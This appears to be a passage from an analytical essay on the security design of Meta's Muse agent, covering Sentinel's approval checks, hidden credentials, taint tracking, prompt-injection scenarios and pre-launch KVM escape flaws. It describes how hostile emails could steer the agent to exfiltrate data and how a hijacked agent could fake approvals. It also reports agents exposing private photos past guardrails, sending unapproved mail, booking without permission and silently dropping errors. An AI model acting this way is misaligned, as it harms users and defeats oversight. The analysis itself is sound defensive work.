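
Meta could have put another strong barrier between the agent and its guards. Adwankar's *The box an agent runs in* examines the cloud machine that Anthropic provides when people use its coding agent, Claude Code, from a phone. Traffic from that machine leaves through a gateway outside it, so an attacker with full control of the machine would still have to get past the gateway. An attacker with the same control over a Muse machine could tamper with Sentinel, because Sentinel runs inside the user's virtual machine.

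However, keeping each person's credentials on that person's virtual machine avoids a central service that holds everyone's. Such a service would be an extremely attractive target, and one break-in could expose every user. Meta's arrangement also fits its plan for a version of the machine that only the user can unlock, which would be hard to offer if the credentials were stored elsewhere.

### Why Meta runs the agent in the cloud

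OpenClaw's users had shown that an agent could run on a person's own computer, but Sheasha gives largely practical reasons for using the cloud. Muse is supposed to work in the background, run several subagents at once and start jobs on a schedule. A laptop stops when its owner closes it, and a phone is poorly suited to compiling code. A cloud machine stays available, has enough memory and storage for what Sheasha calls "real work", and lets the user reach it from any device.

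Other companies have made the same choice. Adwankar finds that agents in general are moving off people's own computers so that people can use them from their phones. The start-up Instinct, for example, rents its agents' machines from another company, E2B. The machine Adwankar examined had two virtual processors and 1.9 GB of memory, about a quarter of the memory users have found on Muse's machines.

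Another argument for the cloud is safety. A personal computer holds things an agent doesn't need to see, such as family photos, saved passwords and browser windows logged in to a bank. An agent running there with the owner's permissions can reach much of this from the start, so the converter in the example would have been far more dangerous on most people's laptops. A new cloud machine contains none of these things, and Muse gets only what the user uploads or connects.

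This benefit shrinks as people connect more accounts and devices to the agent. Running in the cloud would not have protected Summer Yue's data if her OpenClaw agent deleted it through the email access she had given it. Users can also let Muse operate their Mac. The Mac remains a separate computer, but a hijacked agent that can click on its screen can act on it without running on it.

Muse's users face a risk that an agent on a laptop doesn't have, because their virtual machines share physical servers with those of strangers. A single flaw in the hypervisor could endanger many users at once. Users also have to trust Meta with the machine that holds their data. In return, Meta can watch for attacks and repair every machine quickly, which is more than most people can do for their own computers.

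## Meta's case for Sentinel, the process that checks each action

A virtual machine can't stop Muse from misusing a mailbox that its user has connected. Meta gives that job to Sentinel, a separate process that runs on the user's virtual machine but outside the runtime cell. According to Meta's launch post, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Sheasha writes that Muse can't override Sentinel.

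For each request, Sentinel looks for a policy, an existing rule that authorises the action. If it can't find one, it notifies the user and asks for approval, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Because Sentinel asks by default, Meta doesn't have to think of every harmful action before an attacker does, as it would if Sentinel allowed everything except a list of forbidden actions.

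### What users decide in advance

Users set some of these policies when they connect a service, such as whether Muse can send mail or only read it.

GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that connecting a shop, letting Muse read the inbox and authorising a purchase are separate permissions. A user can ask for a gift, close the app and leave Muse to compare the options, but Muse has to come back to the user at the checkout. Meta says every purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method.

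The rule for email is less clear. Meta cites sending an email as an example of a sensitive action that Muse checks with the user first, but also says users can let Muse send mail on their behalf. The simplest explanation is that this permission determines whether Muse can send mail at all, and Muse still checks each message with the user. But Axios reports that Sentinel can allow an action without asking the user to approve it. If that applies to email, users may be able to approve some messages in advance, such as all the invitations to one party.

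Meta's launch post names only emails and purchases as sensitive actions. Vellum, which sells a rival agent, says Muse also stops for confirmation on high-risk web forms. Other actions can do harm too, such as deleting old messages, cancelling a booking or making a private document public. How well Sentinel protects people depends a lot on which of these count as sensitive.

### One email, step by step

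Suppose a user asks Muse to email the landlord about a broken boiler. The user lets Muse read and send mail but hasn't approved this message in advance. Meta's description and outside accounts of the design suggest that the email takes this route:

1. The model writes the email and picks sending it as the next step. The Hatch daemon, the agent's control program, then runs a mail tool inside the runtime cell. James found roughly 68 skills there, for services including Google Workspace and Outlook. Most consisted of written instructions for the agent and a command-line tool or other code.
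2. The tool prepares a request to the mail provider with the landlord's address, the text and a placeholder where the user's credential should go.
3. The request leaves the cell and reaches Sentinel.
4. Sentinel compares the request with the user's permissions. It would block the email if the user had allowed only reading, and let it through if the user had already approved messages like this one. Neither is true here, so the request has to wait.
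5. The user gets an approval request on their phone. If they refuse, the email goes no further.
6. If they approve, Sentinel replaces the placeholder with the real credential and passes the request to the mail provider. The provider sends the email, and Muse learns that it has gone.

Sentinel adds the credential last, so a request it blocks never contains one. The agent also can't skip the check by contacting the mail provider directly, because the provider would reject a request with only a placeholder.

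The description of the placeholder and the swap comes mainly from Vellum, an imperfect source. Vellum ranks its own product first among the alternatives to Muse, with a score of 100, and wrongly states that Muse can't manage desktop software on a user's computer. But it praises this part of Muse's security, which a competitor has little reason to do. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi also reports that Muse uses surrogate tokens in place of passwords. Both accounts fit Meta's statement that Muse can use credentials without seeing them, so the general method is fairly certain even if some details are wrong.

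### Why the agent never sees a password

An agent that knows a password can leak it. An attacker might persuade the model to put the password in an email, or a malicious program in the cell might find it in a file. Training a model to keep secrets only makes a leak less likely. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic on a more dependable approach, which is to keep credentials out of the agent's environment so that it has none to leak.

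According to Vellum, a Muse service called authd stores the real passwords and tokens outside the runtime cell. The agent gets a surrogate, which works a bit like a cloakroom ticket that can be exchanged for a coat at the cloakroom but is useless anywhere else.

This is safe only if Sentinel checks that a request is going to the service the credential belongs to before it swaps in the real one. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could put the surrogate for the user's mailbox token in a request to the attacker's website, and Sentinel would replace it with the real token and send it there.

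Sentinel must also be able to read the requests. Programs normally encrypt what they send to a website, and a process between the two can't change encrypted text or see whom an email is addressed to. So the tools in the cell must either send Sentinel unencrypted requests or use encryption that Sentinel can decrypt. This makes Sentinel a sensitive program, because it handles both the user's messages and the credentials sent with them.

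Meta says its protection also covers passwords that users type into Muse's browser. It has promised to support the password manager 1Password so that Muse can use people's existing logins.

Hiding the password doesn't limit what Muse can do once it has signed in, though. A website usually identifies a signed-in visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data in the browser, and doesn't require the password again until the cookie expires. Until then, the agent can press any button on the site that its user could.

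Those button presses are also harder to check than requests through a connector. A request to send an email has a labelled field for the recipient, so software can easily check the recipient against a rule. In the browser, Muse works from what Vellum calls an accessibility tree, an outline of the page's text, buttons and forms like the one a blind person's screen reader uses. The website supplies the labels in that outline, so a dishonest site can put "Next" on a button that places an order.

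Still, keeping the credentials from the agent greatly limits what an attacker can gain. An attacker who has only hijacked Muse must work through Muse, where Sentinel checks the requests and the user can disconnect the account. A stolen email password, by contrast, would let the attacker keep signing in from anywhere until the owner noticed and changed it.

### Card numbers that work once

Payments need a different solution. Most online shops require a card number, so the agent has to enter one the shop will accept rather than a placeholder.

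Muse can pay with a single-use card number from Stripe's Link wallet instead. It enters that number at checkout, and the charge goes to the payment method the user has saved with Link. Neither Muse nor the shop gets the user's real card number. If someone later steals the single-use number from the shop's records or Muse's files, it won't work for another purchase.

A single-use card number can't be charged again, but a fake shop that tricks both Muse and its user still gets paid once. Meta therefore relies on the separate approval for each purchase, which gives the user a chance to notice an unfamiliar shop or a wrong price.

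Meta says Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which offer some help after a purchase. They include free cover for lost or damaged items, refunds when prices drop, and free returns on eligible purchases. Free returns would help if the agent bought shoes in the wrong size, but would be less useful if it booked a non-refundable flight for the wrong day.

### Who asks the user

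Accounts of Muse differ on whether Sentinel asks the user for approval or makes Muse ask. Meta's launch post contains both versions. It says that Sentinel "asks the person for permission when needed" and, two points later, that Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions.

This could matter a great deal during an attack, because a hijacked agent would benefit from controlling both the question and the answer. Suppose the agent is trying to send bank statements to a stranger. If it writes the question, it can ask "Shall I send the form you signed?" and the user will probably agree. If it also passes on the answer, it can skip the question and report that the user agreed.

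Both tricks fail if Sentinel writes the question from the request it is holding and gets the answer directly from the user. The user would then see the stranger's address and the names of the attached files, regardless of what the agent had claimed in the chat.

SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel presents the notification. Vellum describes structured confirmation dialogs in the app, which also sound more like a fixed form than a message the agent has written. Most likely, both versions are true. Muse asks in conversation because Meta has trained it to check before important steps, and Sentinel asks when none of its policies covers the request.

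Only Sentinel's question offers much protection from a hijacked agent, and only if Sentinel ignores any permission that Muse reports having received. Users might find this annoying, because they could tell Muse in the chat to go ahead and then have to confirm the same thing again. But if Meta had Sentinel skip its question whenever Muse reported that the user had agreed, a hijacked agent could approve its own requests.

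### Tracking what the agent has read

Permissions alone can't always separate a good email from a bad one. If a user lets Muse answer routine messages for an hour without asking for approval, a reply to the landlord and a reply that leaks private data may both be allowed. Sentinel could tell them apart more easily if it had information about what influenced each reply.

Vellum reports that when one of the agent's processes takes in web content or other data from outsiders, Sentinel marks the process as tainted. A tainted process can no longer use the network on its own, so a person has to approve anything it tries to do outside the machine.

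Sentinel does the tracking with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when certain events occur, such as a process opening a file or a network connection. Because the kernel handles incoming data, these programs can record that the agent has read something untrustworthy without relying on the agent to report it.

Microsoft describes a more general version of the idea, called information-flow control, in an article about making agents secure. Every piece of data has labels that record how trustworthy it is and who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces, the result gets the strictest label that covers all of them, which mathematicians call the least upper bound. A summary of the user's own notes and a stranger's email is untrusted, because the email is. The permitted readers shrink in the same way:

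readers(summary) = readers(document A) ∩ readers(document B)

If Alice and Bob can read document A while Bob and Carol can read document B, only Bob can read a summary of both.

Before each action, a separate program checks the labels and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. Microsoft argues that this makes the protection guaranteed rather than probable, because an attacker can't change the labels and the program doesn't rely on the model's judgement. An attacker's email is still labelled untrusted, however persuasive its text is.

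The guarantee makes an assistant less useful because almost everything it reads comes from somebody else. An agent that goes through the inbox every morning would be tainted by the first message. If Sentinel then required approval for every reply, the agent would save the user little effort. If Meta made exceptions for routine messages, attackers would try to make their requests look routine.

Marking whole processes, as Vellum describes, makes this harder. The Hatch daemon handles nearly everything that passes between the model and the tools, including the user's instructions and strangers' emails, so the mark on the daemon can't show which of these led to a particular request. Unless Meta clears the mark between tasks or tracks the data more finely, the daemon would stay marked almost permanently. But clearing the mark is risky, because the agent may have saved something from a hostile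 email in its memory.

### The email with hidden instructions

The model's training or hatch-safety might catch the fake delivery notice that tells Muse to forward three bank statements to a stranger. If neither does, whether the statements are sent depends mostly on what the user has allowed.

**The user hasn't connected the mailbox.** Muse can have its own email address, and people can send it only the messages they want it to handle. Bell (2026), in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*, recommends this to people who don't want to give Muse access to a whole inbox. If the user forwards the delivery notice, the hidden text may come with it, but Muse can't search the user's mailbox for bank statements. The attacker could still target anything else Muse has access to, such as files the user has uploaded.

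Suppose the user has let Muse read mail but not send it. If an attacker gets Muse to find the account statements and try to forward them, Sentinel blocks the request because it breaks a simple rule. The attacker then needs another way to get the data out, such as having Muse open a web address that contains the account numbers. To stop that, Sentinel would have to recognise when a request that looks like ordinary browsing is carrying private data.

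Each time Muse tries to send an email, Sentinel holds the request until the user approves it. If an attacker tricks Muse into trying to send three bank statements to an unknown address, a user who had only asked it to tidy their inbox should be suspicious. The attack succeeds if the user taps "approve" without reading the request, or is fooled by an address that looks like their accountant's.

**If the user has approved sending in advance**, the danger is greatest, because Sentinel finds a policy that covers the email, adds the real credential and sends the statements without asking the user. Keeping the password secret makes no difference, because the attacker wanted the statements and Muse could get them without the password. Taint tracking might still prevent this by cancelling the advance approval once Muse has read the delivery notice. A narrower permission, such as one that covers only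 replies to known contacts, would also help.

James's experiment shows how much data can leave by a permitted route. If all of Muse's traffic goes through Sentinel, Sentinel must have let the 6.8 GB through. James had asked for the files, but he reported the export to Meta's bug bounty programme because he was concerned that an ordinary conversation and a connected storage account were enough to get internal files and sensitive material out of the machine.

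### A check that doesn't rely on the agent

The best argument for Sentinel is that it can work even when an attacker completely controls the agent. Instructing the model to ask before sending any email is less secure. A good model would nearly always follow that instruction, but a hostile email can claim that the user has already given permission, and the model may then send an email without asking.

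Sentinel checks actions against the user's permissions, which are stored on the host, where the agent can't edit them and nothing in an email can change them. Another Microsoft article argues for this approach for agents in general, because a prompt can't guarantee what an agent will do and an agent can bypass any control within its reach. The article recommends letting the agent act freely inside its own environment and enforcing the rules from outside.

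This also means Meta doesn't need to know why an agent has gone wrong. The model may have fallen for an attack or misunderstood its user, or a malicious program may have taken over the whole cell. In each case, the forbidden email produces the same request, and Sentinel can block it for the same reason. Training has to address each cause separately, and it can't stop a program that replaces the agent.

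The argument is strongest for simple rules, such as "this user has not allowed sending", which ordinary code can apply consistently. It is weaker if Sentinel has to judge whether an email is suspicious, because that probably requires another AI model, which an attacker can also try to fool. Sentinel may well do both. Meta's launch post calls it an "agent", which suggests that it may make some judgments, while SiliconANGLE describes it as matching requests to policies, which is closer to applying simple rules.

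By a rough calculation, a second check could cut an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts from about 26% to about 3%. The 26% is based on the 0.3% success rate that Gray Swan measured for the bare model. The 3% assumes that every success leads to an approval request and that users refuse nine of every ten harmful requests, which lowers the chance per attempt to 0.03% (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3%).

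The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption. Real users may do better if the first strange request makes them suspicious, or worse if they are so used to approving requests that they hardly look. If they have approved the action in advance and taint tracking doesn't cancel that approval, Sentinel won't prompt them, and the attacker's chance stays at 26%.

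## What employees reported in launch week, and why Meta launched

On 8 September, the day Meta launched Muse, Reuters reported on internal posts by employees who were testing the agent. Paul had seen the posts, some of them written that week, and described four. One employee reported a security failure, two found Muse unreliable, and one was delighted with it. Meta did not respond when Reuters asked about the incidents.

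### The party photos

The most serious post describes an agent that got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private photos in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Somebody had asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. Reuters gives no more detail.

This was a security failure, because the agent reached private data that a guardrail should have blocked. Nothing in the account points to an attacker. The request was harmless, and the agent seems to have gone too far in carrying it out. Defences against prompt injection don't prevent this kind of failure, because there are no hidden instructions to detect.

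The post could be a minor problem for Meta or a very damaging one, depending on which guardrail failed. If it was just an instruction to the model, such as to look only at the pictures provided, this is the kind of failure Meta expected when it decided not to rely on the model alone. If it was a permission Sentinel was enforcing, the incident contradicts Sheasha's claim that Muse can't override Sentinel.

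The agent may also have found a route that no rule covered. For example, the user might not have connected a photo service but might have signed in to iCloud in Muse's browser, or let Muse operate a Mac with the same photos on it. Sentinel could then have enforced all its rules correctly and the agent could still have reached the photos. This would be as bad for the user as a broken rule, but to fix it Meta would have to find every route to the photos rather than repair Sentinel.

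"Exposed" is ambiguous too. The agent may have shown the photos to somebody who had no right to see them, or it may only have opened more of its user's library than the user intended. The virtual machine probably didn't fail in either case, since iCloud runs on Apple's servers and the agent most likely used access that someone had given it.

An approval request might not have helped much either. Someone who had just asked about party pictures would think it reasonable for Muse to open iCloud, and might approve without realising that the agent could then see years of other photos.

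### Repeated logins and missed tickets

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, posted about having to log back in repeatedly, sometimes several times within a few minutes. This is a reliability failure. Reuters doesn't make clear whether he was logged out of Muse itself or a connected account. If it was Muse, the fault was probably in how Meta's app keeps people signed in. If it was a connected account, the service that manages Muse's credentials may have failed to renew a token, or the other company may have ended the session because it distrusted a login from a cloud computer.

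This post isn't evidence that anyone's data was at risk, because wrongly locking people out is safer than wrongly letting them in. Frequent logins do weaken security, though, because people who type the same password many times a day stop paying attention to where they type it, so a fake login page can fool them more easily.

Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly, and reported "many failure modes that made it unreliable". Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. It silently ignored other errors, and sometimes turned the monitoring off "for no apparent reason".

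This is also a reliability failure, and it involves the parts of Muse that carry out tasks, such as the Hatch daemon and the browser, rather than its security components. It's awkward for Meta because the ability to keep working in the background is one of its main reasons for running the agent in the cloud, and a simple page-refreshing program on a laptop can do this job.

Reuters doesn't identify the sites or establish whether they caused the trouble. Ticket sellers try hard to keep automated buyers out, so a site may have blocked Muse. Or Meta may have limited how long such jobs could run because of their cost. Checking a page once a minute means 1,440 checks a day, which gets expensive if the model has to read the page every time. Gizmodo, drawing on WIRED's reporting, notes that Hatch apparently uses more tokens (the small units of text a model processes) than standard chatbots and coding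 tools. Whatever the cause, Muse should have told the user that it had stopped.

This post is relevant to safety because Muse didn't send that message. Users who aren't watching rely on Muse's notifications and activity log to learn what it has done. Someone who isn't told that a page didn't refresh can lose a concert ticket, but the harm could be much greater if Muse didn't report a failed payment or a cancellation it left half finished. The employee described only the ticket problem, so it is unknown whether Muse also failed to report more important errors.

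### The honeymoon

The favourable post came from an employee who had used Muse to arrange the logistics of a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. The employee wrote that Muse had been so useful it became "the third participant". Reuters doesn't report which accounts Muse used or whether it paid for anything.

This is decent evidence that Muse could handle a long and complicated job, at least for one person, but weak evidence that it is safe. Even if nothing went wrong on the trip, that wouldn't rule out a fault with a 13% chance of occurring on any given day, because about one 21-day trip in 20 would avoid such a fault by chance (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). A fault that common would be intolerable in a product for millions of people. We also learn little from the trip about how Muse behaves under attack, since there is no sign that anyone attacked it.

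### How much four posts can show

The posts are probably genuine, since Reuters saw them, named one of the writers and included one that favoured Meta. But employees chose what to post, and a reporter then chose these four. People are more likely to write about a nasty surprise or a wonderful holiday than about an agent that sorted their inbox without incident. Paul writes that employees flagged serious security "flaws" but describes only one, involving the photos.

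The biggest gap in Reuters' reporting is that it doesn't say how many employees tested Muse, how many tasks they gave it or how many of those tasks went wrong. One exposed photo library would be alarming among 500 testers but would look like a rare fault among 50,000. Even rare faults hurt a lot of people when a product is popular. A fault that struck one user in 50,000 on an average day would have struck 50 people on 16 October, when Muse had 2.5 million users.

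Two other articles cover the posts, but both depend on Reuters, so neither confirms them independently. The technology site Implicator relied on the Reuters report, and the Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent* is that report under a different headline.

Paul reports that major technical and security incidents across Meta rose 40% from the year before, because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents, and that the time staff spent "firefighting" them rose 70%. The average incident therefore took about 21% more staff time (1.7 / 1.4 ≈ 1.21). These figures cover the whole company, so they don't measure how often Muse failed, but they suggest that Meta launched a complicated new agent when its engineers already had more to repair.

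### What earlier testers found

More evidence comes from Jyoti Mann, a reporter at The Information, who wrote about the internal tests shortly before the launch. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* describes an extensive effort to make the agent safe before release. Shopifreaks' *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026), which summarises Mann's reporting, lists several things that went wrong:

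- Hatch changed the password on an employee's health-tracking account by itself.
- It sent an email after the tester had told it to clear the message first.
- It moved a tester's Chase Travel points into a Hyatt account instead of booking a hotel.
- It steered another tester to a scam site.
- Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, got it to reveal a password simply by emailing the account it had access to.

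Mann works for a different publication, so these cases support Reuters' general account of an agent that sometimes did things its users hadn't allowed, but they don't confirm the photo incident.

An approval request should prevent mistakes like the email. The travel points are a harder case because the tester had presumably wanted the agent to use the travel account, and a broad permission to book a hotel could have covered the transfer. People often pay for a Hyatt room by moving points to Hyatt first, so the agent may have completed half of a sensible plan and then stopped. Such transfers are usually irreversible, so an approval request would have helped only if it had appeared just before the transfer and made clear that the points were about to move.

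Marlinspike's test was a prompt injection, and it matters most for Meta's claim that the agent never sees a real credential. If Hatch revealed the stored login for a connected account, that protection either failed or didn't exist yet. But the password could also have been in an old email or in something Marlinspike had typed to the agent. Hiding the credentials for connected accounts doesn't protect passwords stored in emails.

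A person familiar with the work told Mann that all of this happened before Meta added its current safety layer. Shopifreaks calls this layer a "hard gate" that makes the agent wait for the user's approval before it sends mail, opens a browser or connects to a network. If the source is right, Meta learned from its testers and made a substantial change. But the source is anonymous and may have wanted Meta to look careful.

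The description of the gate is also stricter than Meta's account of the product it launched. Sentinel can let a request through without asking the user if a policy already covers it. An agent that needed permission for every network connection would be too annoying to use. Most likely, the agent has to pass a check at each of these points, but the user is prompted only sometimes.

Paul gives no date for the post about the photo incident, so it is unclear whether the gate was in place when the incident happened. By the source's account, the gate was already in place when Shopifreaks published its summary on 6 September, and Reuters saw posts from the week of the launch. If the agent exposed the photos that week on a version with the gate, the new protection had already missed something serious. If the incident was older, the gate may have been part of Meta's response to it.

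### The delay from April

Vishal Shah, the Meta vice president, told Paul that the company had initially delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. Meta may have planned to release it in April, which would make the delay about five months, or it may have decided in April to postpone a later release, which would make the delay shorter.

In an earlier article, *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users*, Babu relays a report by The Information that Meta aimed to finish internal testing of Hatch by the end of June. That target could have been a new date after a cancelled April launch or part of a schedule that Meta had just extended, and the reporting doesn't show which. Testing continued into July, when Meta opened it to employees outside the lab that had built the agent.

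The extra months brought improvements. An agent launched in April would probably have used the first Muse Spark to read people's email, and test attacks succeeded far more often against that model than against the July version. If Mann's source is right about the timing, the agent might also have lacked the gate. So the delay is good evidence that Meta was willing to hold the product back for security at least once.

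This doesn't show that Meta delayed the agent for long enough. Just before the launch, engineers were still rushing to fix reported ways of escaping the virtual machine, and employees were still posting about the agent's faults.

### The "minimum bar"

Shah said the additional work allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" and "hit the minimum bar" for putting it into people's hands. Any decision to release a product involves a minimum, but Shah didn't explain what this one was, so outsiders can't check whether Muse met it or whether it was high enough. The minimum could have been a maximum success rate for attacks, a number of weeks without a serious incident, or the judgement of a few executives.

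Shah also argued that nobody can promise there will never be a mistake, but that Meta had designed every part of the architecture to be as safe, secure and private as it could. Whether Muse was ready depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. The point about mistakes is clearly true, and a company that waited for a perfect agent would never release one, but the same point applies to an agent that makes one serious mistake a year and to one that makes one a day, so it doesn't show that Muse was ready.

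Shah's argument therefore depends on the architecture. If the virtual machine, the hidden credentials and Sentinel reliably keep mistakes small, Meta can reasonably launch an agent that makes quite a few of them. The ticket monitoring failure fits this argument well, since it apparently led to nothing worse than a missed sale, but the photo incident does not, because the agent got around a guardrail meant to contain it.

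There is also a reasonable case for not waiting longer. Meta's employees know more about software than most people and probably give an agent different jobs, so some faults will appear only when the public starts using it. Meta limited the first release to adults in the United States and opened its bug bounty programme to everyone on the same day. People like the honeymooner also lose out when a useful product is delayed.

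Still, Meta set the standard for launch itself, and it had strong commercial reasons to decide that Muse was good enough. According to Paul, the company expected to invest more than $130 billion in AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026 and was looking for a business beyond advertising to justify the spending. Muse was the centrepiece of that plan. These commercial reasons don't mean that Shah's judgement was wrong.

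Paul reported in November that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had dismissed calls for industry-wide safety standards, arguing that companies already want to build safe products so that they can earn customers' trust and avoid legal trouble. The argument about trust is somewhat persuasive, since people can quickly disconnect their accounts from Muse. The argument about legal trouble is weaker, because Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

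### Employees as testers

Meta answered its employees' complaints more fully in November, in response to later posts, some by people who feared that Muse was mixing up users' accounts. Ma reports that a spokesperson called employee testing core to developing the product and said it was meant to generate feedback for building privacy safeguards. The spokesperson also said that employees' versions of Muse differ from the public's.

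The first part of this answer is persuasive up to a point, because Paul found that many of the November posts came from a group where employees report problems to the team building Muse. Such a group will be full of complaints however good the product is, and Meta would have more reason to worry if employees had found no problems.

The point about versions is a limited defense for Meta. An employee's version may have an experimental function that causes a fault the public will never see, but it may also be newer than the public version, so the fault could reach the public later. And if the versions differ enough for Meta to dismiss the faults employees find, months of employee testing are also weaker evidence that the public version is safe.

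The September posts were probably about a version of Muse close to the public one, since Meta was about to release it and at least some employees should have been testing something very similar. But Reuters doesn't identify the version behind any of the four posts, and Meta hasn't applied its argument about versions to these incidents.

### Was Muse ready?

Employees were still reporting serious faults, but those reports alone don't show that Muse wasn't ready. Nearly all large software has known faults when it comes out, and even a good product will produce some alarming posts if it has many inventive testers.

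Suppose an unready agent had a 90% chance of prompting at least one post as worrying as the one about the photos, and a ready agent had a 60% chance. Someone who had thought Muse equally likely to be ready or unready should then raise their estimate that it was unready from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). The 90% and 60% are guesses, but as long as the two chances are fairly close, the post is only weak evidence that Muse was unready. It would be much stronger evidence if Meta knew the public version had the same fault and launched it anyway.

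The reports alone don't prove the opposite claim, that testing was working, either. Testing protects the public only if the company fixes what it finds, or delays the product when it can't. There is some evidence that Meta did this for the faults Mann described, because a source connects them with a period before the gate. But the gate didn't end the problem. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in one of the posts from after the launch, an employee complained that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

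This defence is much weaker for the September posts. Meta launched Muse on a Tuesday, so anything employees had posted "this week" was at most a couple of days old. That is enough time to fix a simple bug, but hardly enough to find out how an agent got around a guardrail, fix the cause and check that other routes are closed. Meta can update everyone's virtual machine after a launch, and may have done so here. If the fault was in the public version, anyone who signed up would have had it until Meta issued an update.

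## Does the virtual machine hold? The escapes found before launch

Meta's promise that nobody else's agent can reach a user's Muse depends on KVM, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. In the two weeks before launch, Meta's engineers were rushing to fix flaws that made it possible to break through KVM. Koebler reported this on 5 October 2026 on the news site 404 Media, drawing on internal posts, security documents and an anonymous source at Meta.

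### What an escape can reach

KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is a part of the Linux kernel that lets one physical server, the host, run many virtual machines, or guests. (Here, "host" means the server itself, not the "host side" inside each Muse machine, where Sentinel runs.) Each guest's operating system manages memory as if it had a whole computer. KVM translates the guest's memory addresses into locations in the server's real memory and has to make sure that those locations belong to that guest. A mistake in this process can let a guest change the host's memory.

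Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's Project Zero security team, described KVM as the standard hypervisor for Linux clouds, used by almost all the large cloud companies apart from Microsoft's Azure. So Meta chose software that many experts have studied and that has kept strangers' virtual machines apart for years. But when someone publishes a flaw in KVM, attackers learn of a possible way into Meta's servers.

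In a KVM escape, a program inside a guest breaks through to the host. This is much worse than a breach of the runtime cell, which puts only one person's data at risk.

A program that gets out of the virtual machine can take over the physical server. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, a notice to its IT staff about one such escape, the attacker could then control every other virtual machine on the server or crash them all at once. If a server had 2,048 GiB of memory and gave each Muse machine the 7.7 GiB that users have found on theirs, it could hold about 265 of them. An attacker couldn't choose whose machines those were, so an escape would be a poor way to target a particular person but would suit a thief who wanted as many strangers' mailboxes as possible.

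The server is also part of Meta's network. An attacker who controls it can try to contact other Meta computers, which may trust it more than they would a computer on the public internet. Meta's bug bounty page puts this in its highest class of risk, "Compromise of Meta production and users beyond Muse".

### The push that began on 27 August

On 27 August 2026, Meta started what its executives called "a service hardening push", an effort to make the systems behind Muse harder to attack. That left 11 full days before the launch on 8 September. Koebler reports that the problem reached Mark Zuckerberg and that several security teams worked nights and weekends on it.

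The best evidence for this is a post that three executives wrote to Meta's core infrastructure team on 18 September, ten days after the launch. The executives were Surupa Biswas, the vice president in charge of that team's area; Francois Richard, a vice president of engineering; and Josh Barry, a senior director. They described a "mad dash" by several teams, which they attributed to "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" and "heightened awareness of agentic safety issues".

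The spike in reported escapes probably had several sources. Researchers outside Meta had been publishing flaws in KVM that summer, others had been attacking Muse itself in the private bug bounty programme that Sheasha says Meta ran before launch, and Meta's own engineers were looking too. Koebler writes that Meta's engineers found several vulnerabilities, including several in the Linux virtualisation software. People in security often call a method of escape an "escape" even if nobody has used it on a real victim, and nothing in the post, as Koebler quotes it, suggests that anyone had broken out of a Muse machine to steal data.

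Koebler mentions the hacking sprees by AI agents from OpenAI and other companies. These are relevant because Muse can write and run code. Meta has to defend its servers against malicious users and against an agent that tries to escape its virtual machine while working on a task.

The executives also called Muse "a fundamentally different paradigm", because Meta now hosts and runs agents for its users. For most of its history, Meta mainly ran its own code on its servers, so it could let them communicate with one another fairly freely. Muse lets any adult who signs up run programs they choose on a Meta server, much as Amazon and Google do for their cloud customers. Amazon and Google designed their networks around the danger of running customers' programs from the start, but Meta seems to have been adapting parts of its network in the last days before launch.

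The post says the work took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Only two weekends fell between 27 August and 8 September, so some of the work probably continued after the public had started using Muse. That doesn't necessarily reflect badly on Meta, because engineers normally close the worst holes first and spend longer on general improvements, and Koebler reports that teams worked to fix the vulnerabilities in the lead-up to launch. But Meta hasn't published the date on which it closed the last of them. On launch day it told the public that each Muse was "contained so no one else's agent can reach it". The design is meant to ensure this, but without that date we can't tell whether it was true of every server that morning.

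### The Linux flaw from July

Koebler reports that at least one of Meta's vulnerabilities was related to a KVM exploit that became public in July, and links to coverage of Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a 16-year-old flaw.

*Januscape* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published the details of a flaw that had been in Linux since August 2010. It is a "use-after-free" error, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up, and it let a guest virtual machine corrupt the memory of the host's kernel. The flaw affected both Intel and AMD processors, and no publicly documented KVM escape had worked on both before.

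Linux's developers released repaired kernels on 4 July, two days before the flaw and a working exploit became public, according to Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026). But companies that run servers often wait for their supplier to package a new kernel, and Cozystack, which makes cloud software, was still waiting for a repaired version of the Linux system it uses. On 11 July, Arnold's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026) listed fixes as pending for all seven affected releases of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

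The danger was serious, though probably less so for Muse than for an ordinary cloud service. Severity scores ranged from 7.8 to 9.3 out of 10. The demonstration Arnold describes only crashed the host, but some reports claimed that a full exploit existed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* said in July that there were no known attacks using it.

According to the University of Michigan, an attacker using Januscape needs root (administrator) access inside the guest, and the host must allow nested virtualisation, which means running one virtual machine inside another.

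People who rent an ordinary cloud server have root access to it from the start. Muse's agent has root access only inside its cell, so a hostile program would have to break out of the cell before it could try Januscape. But the cell also depends on a Linux kernel, so if Meta were slow to update Linux, both barriers could be weak at once.

Muse may not need nested virtualisation, since the cell is a container. Arnold recommended turning the feature off until patched kernels were available. If Meta had it off all along, Januscape itself could not have worked against Muse, but Meta hasn't disclosed whether it was off.

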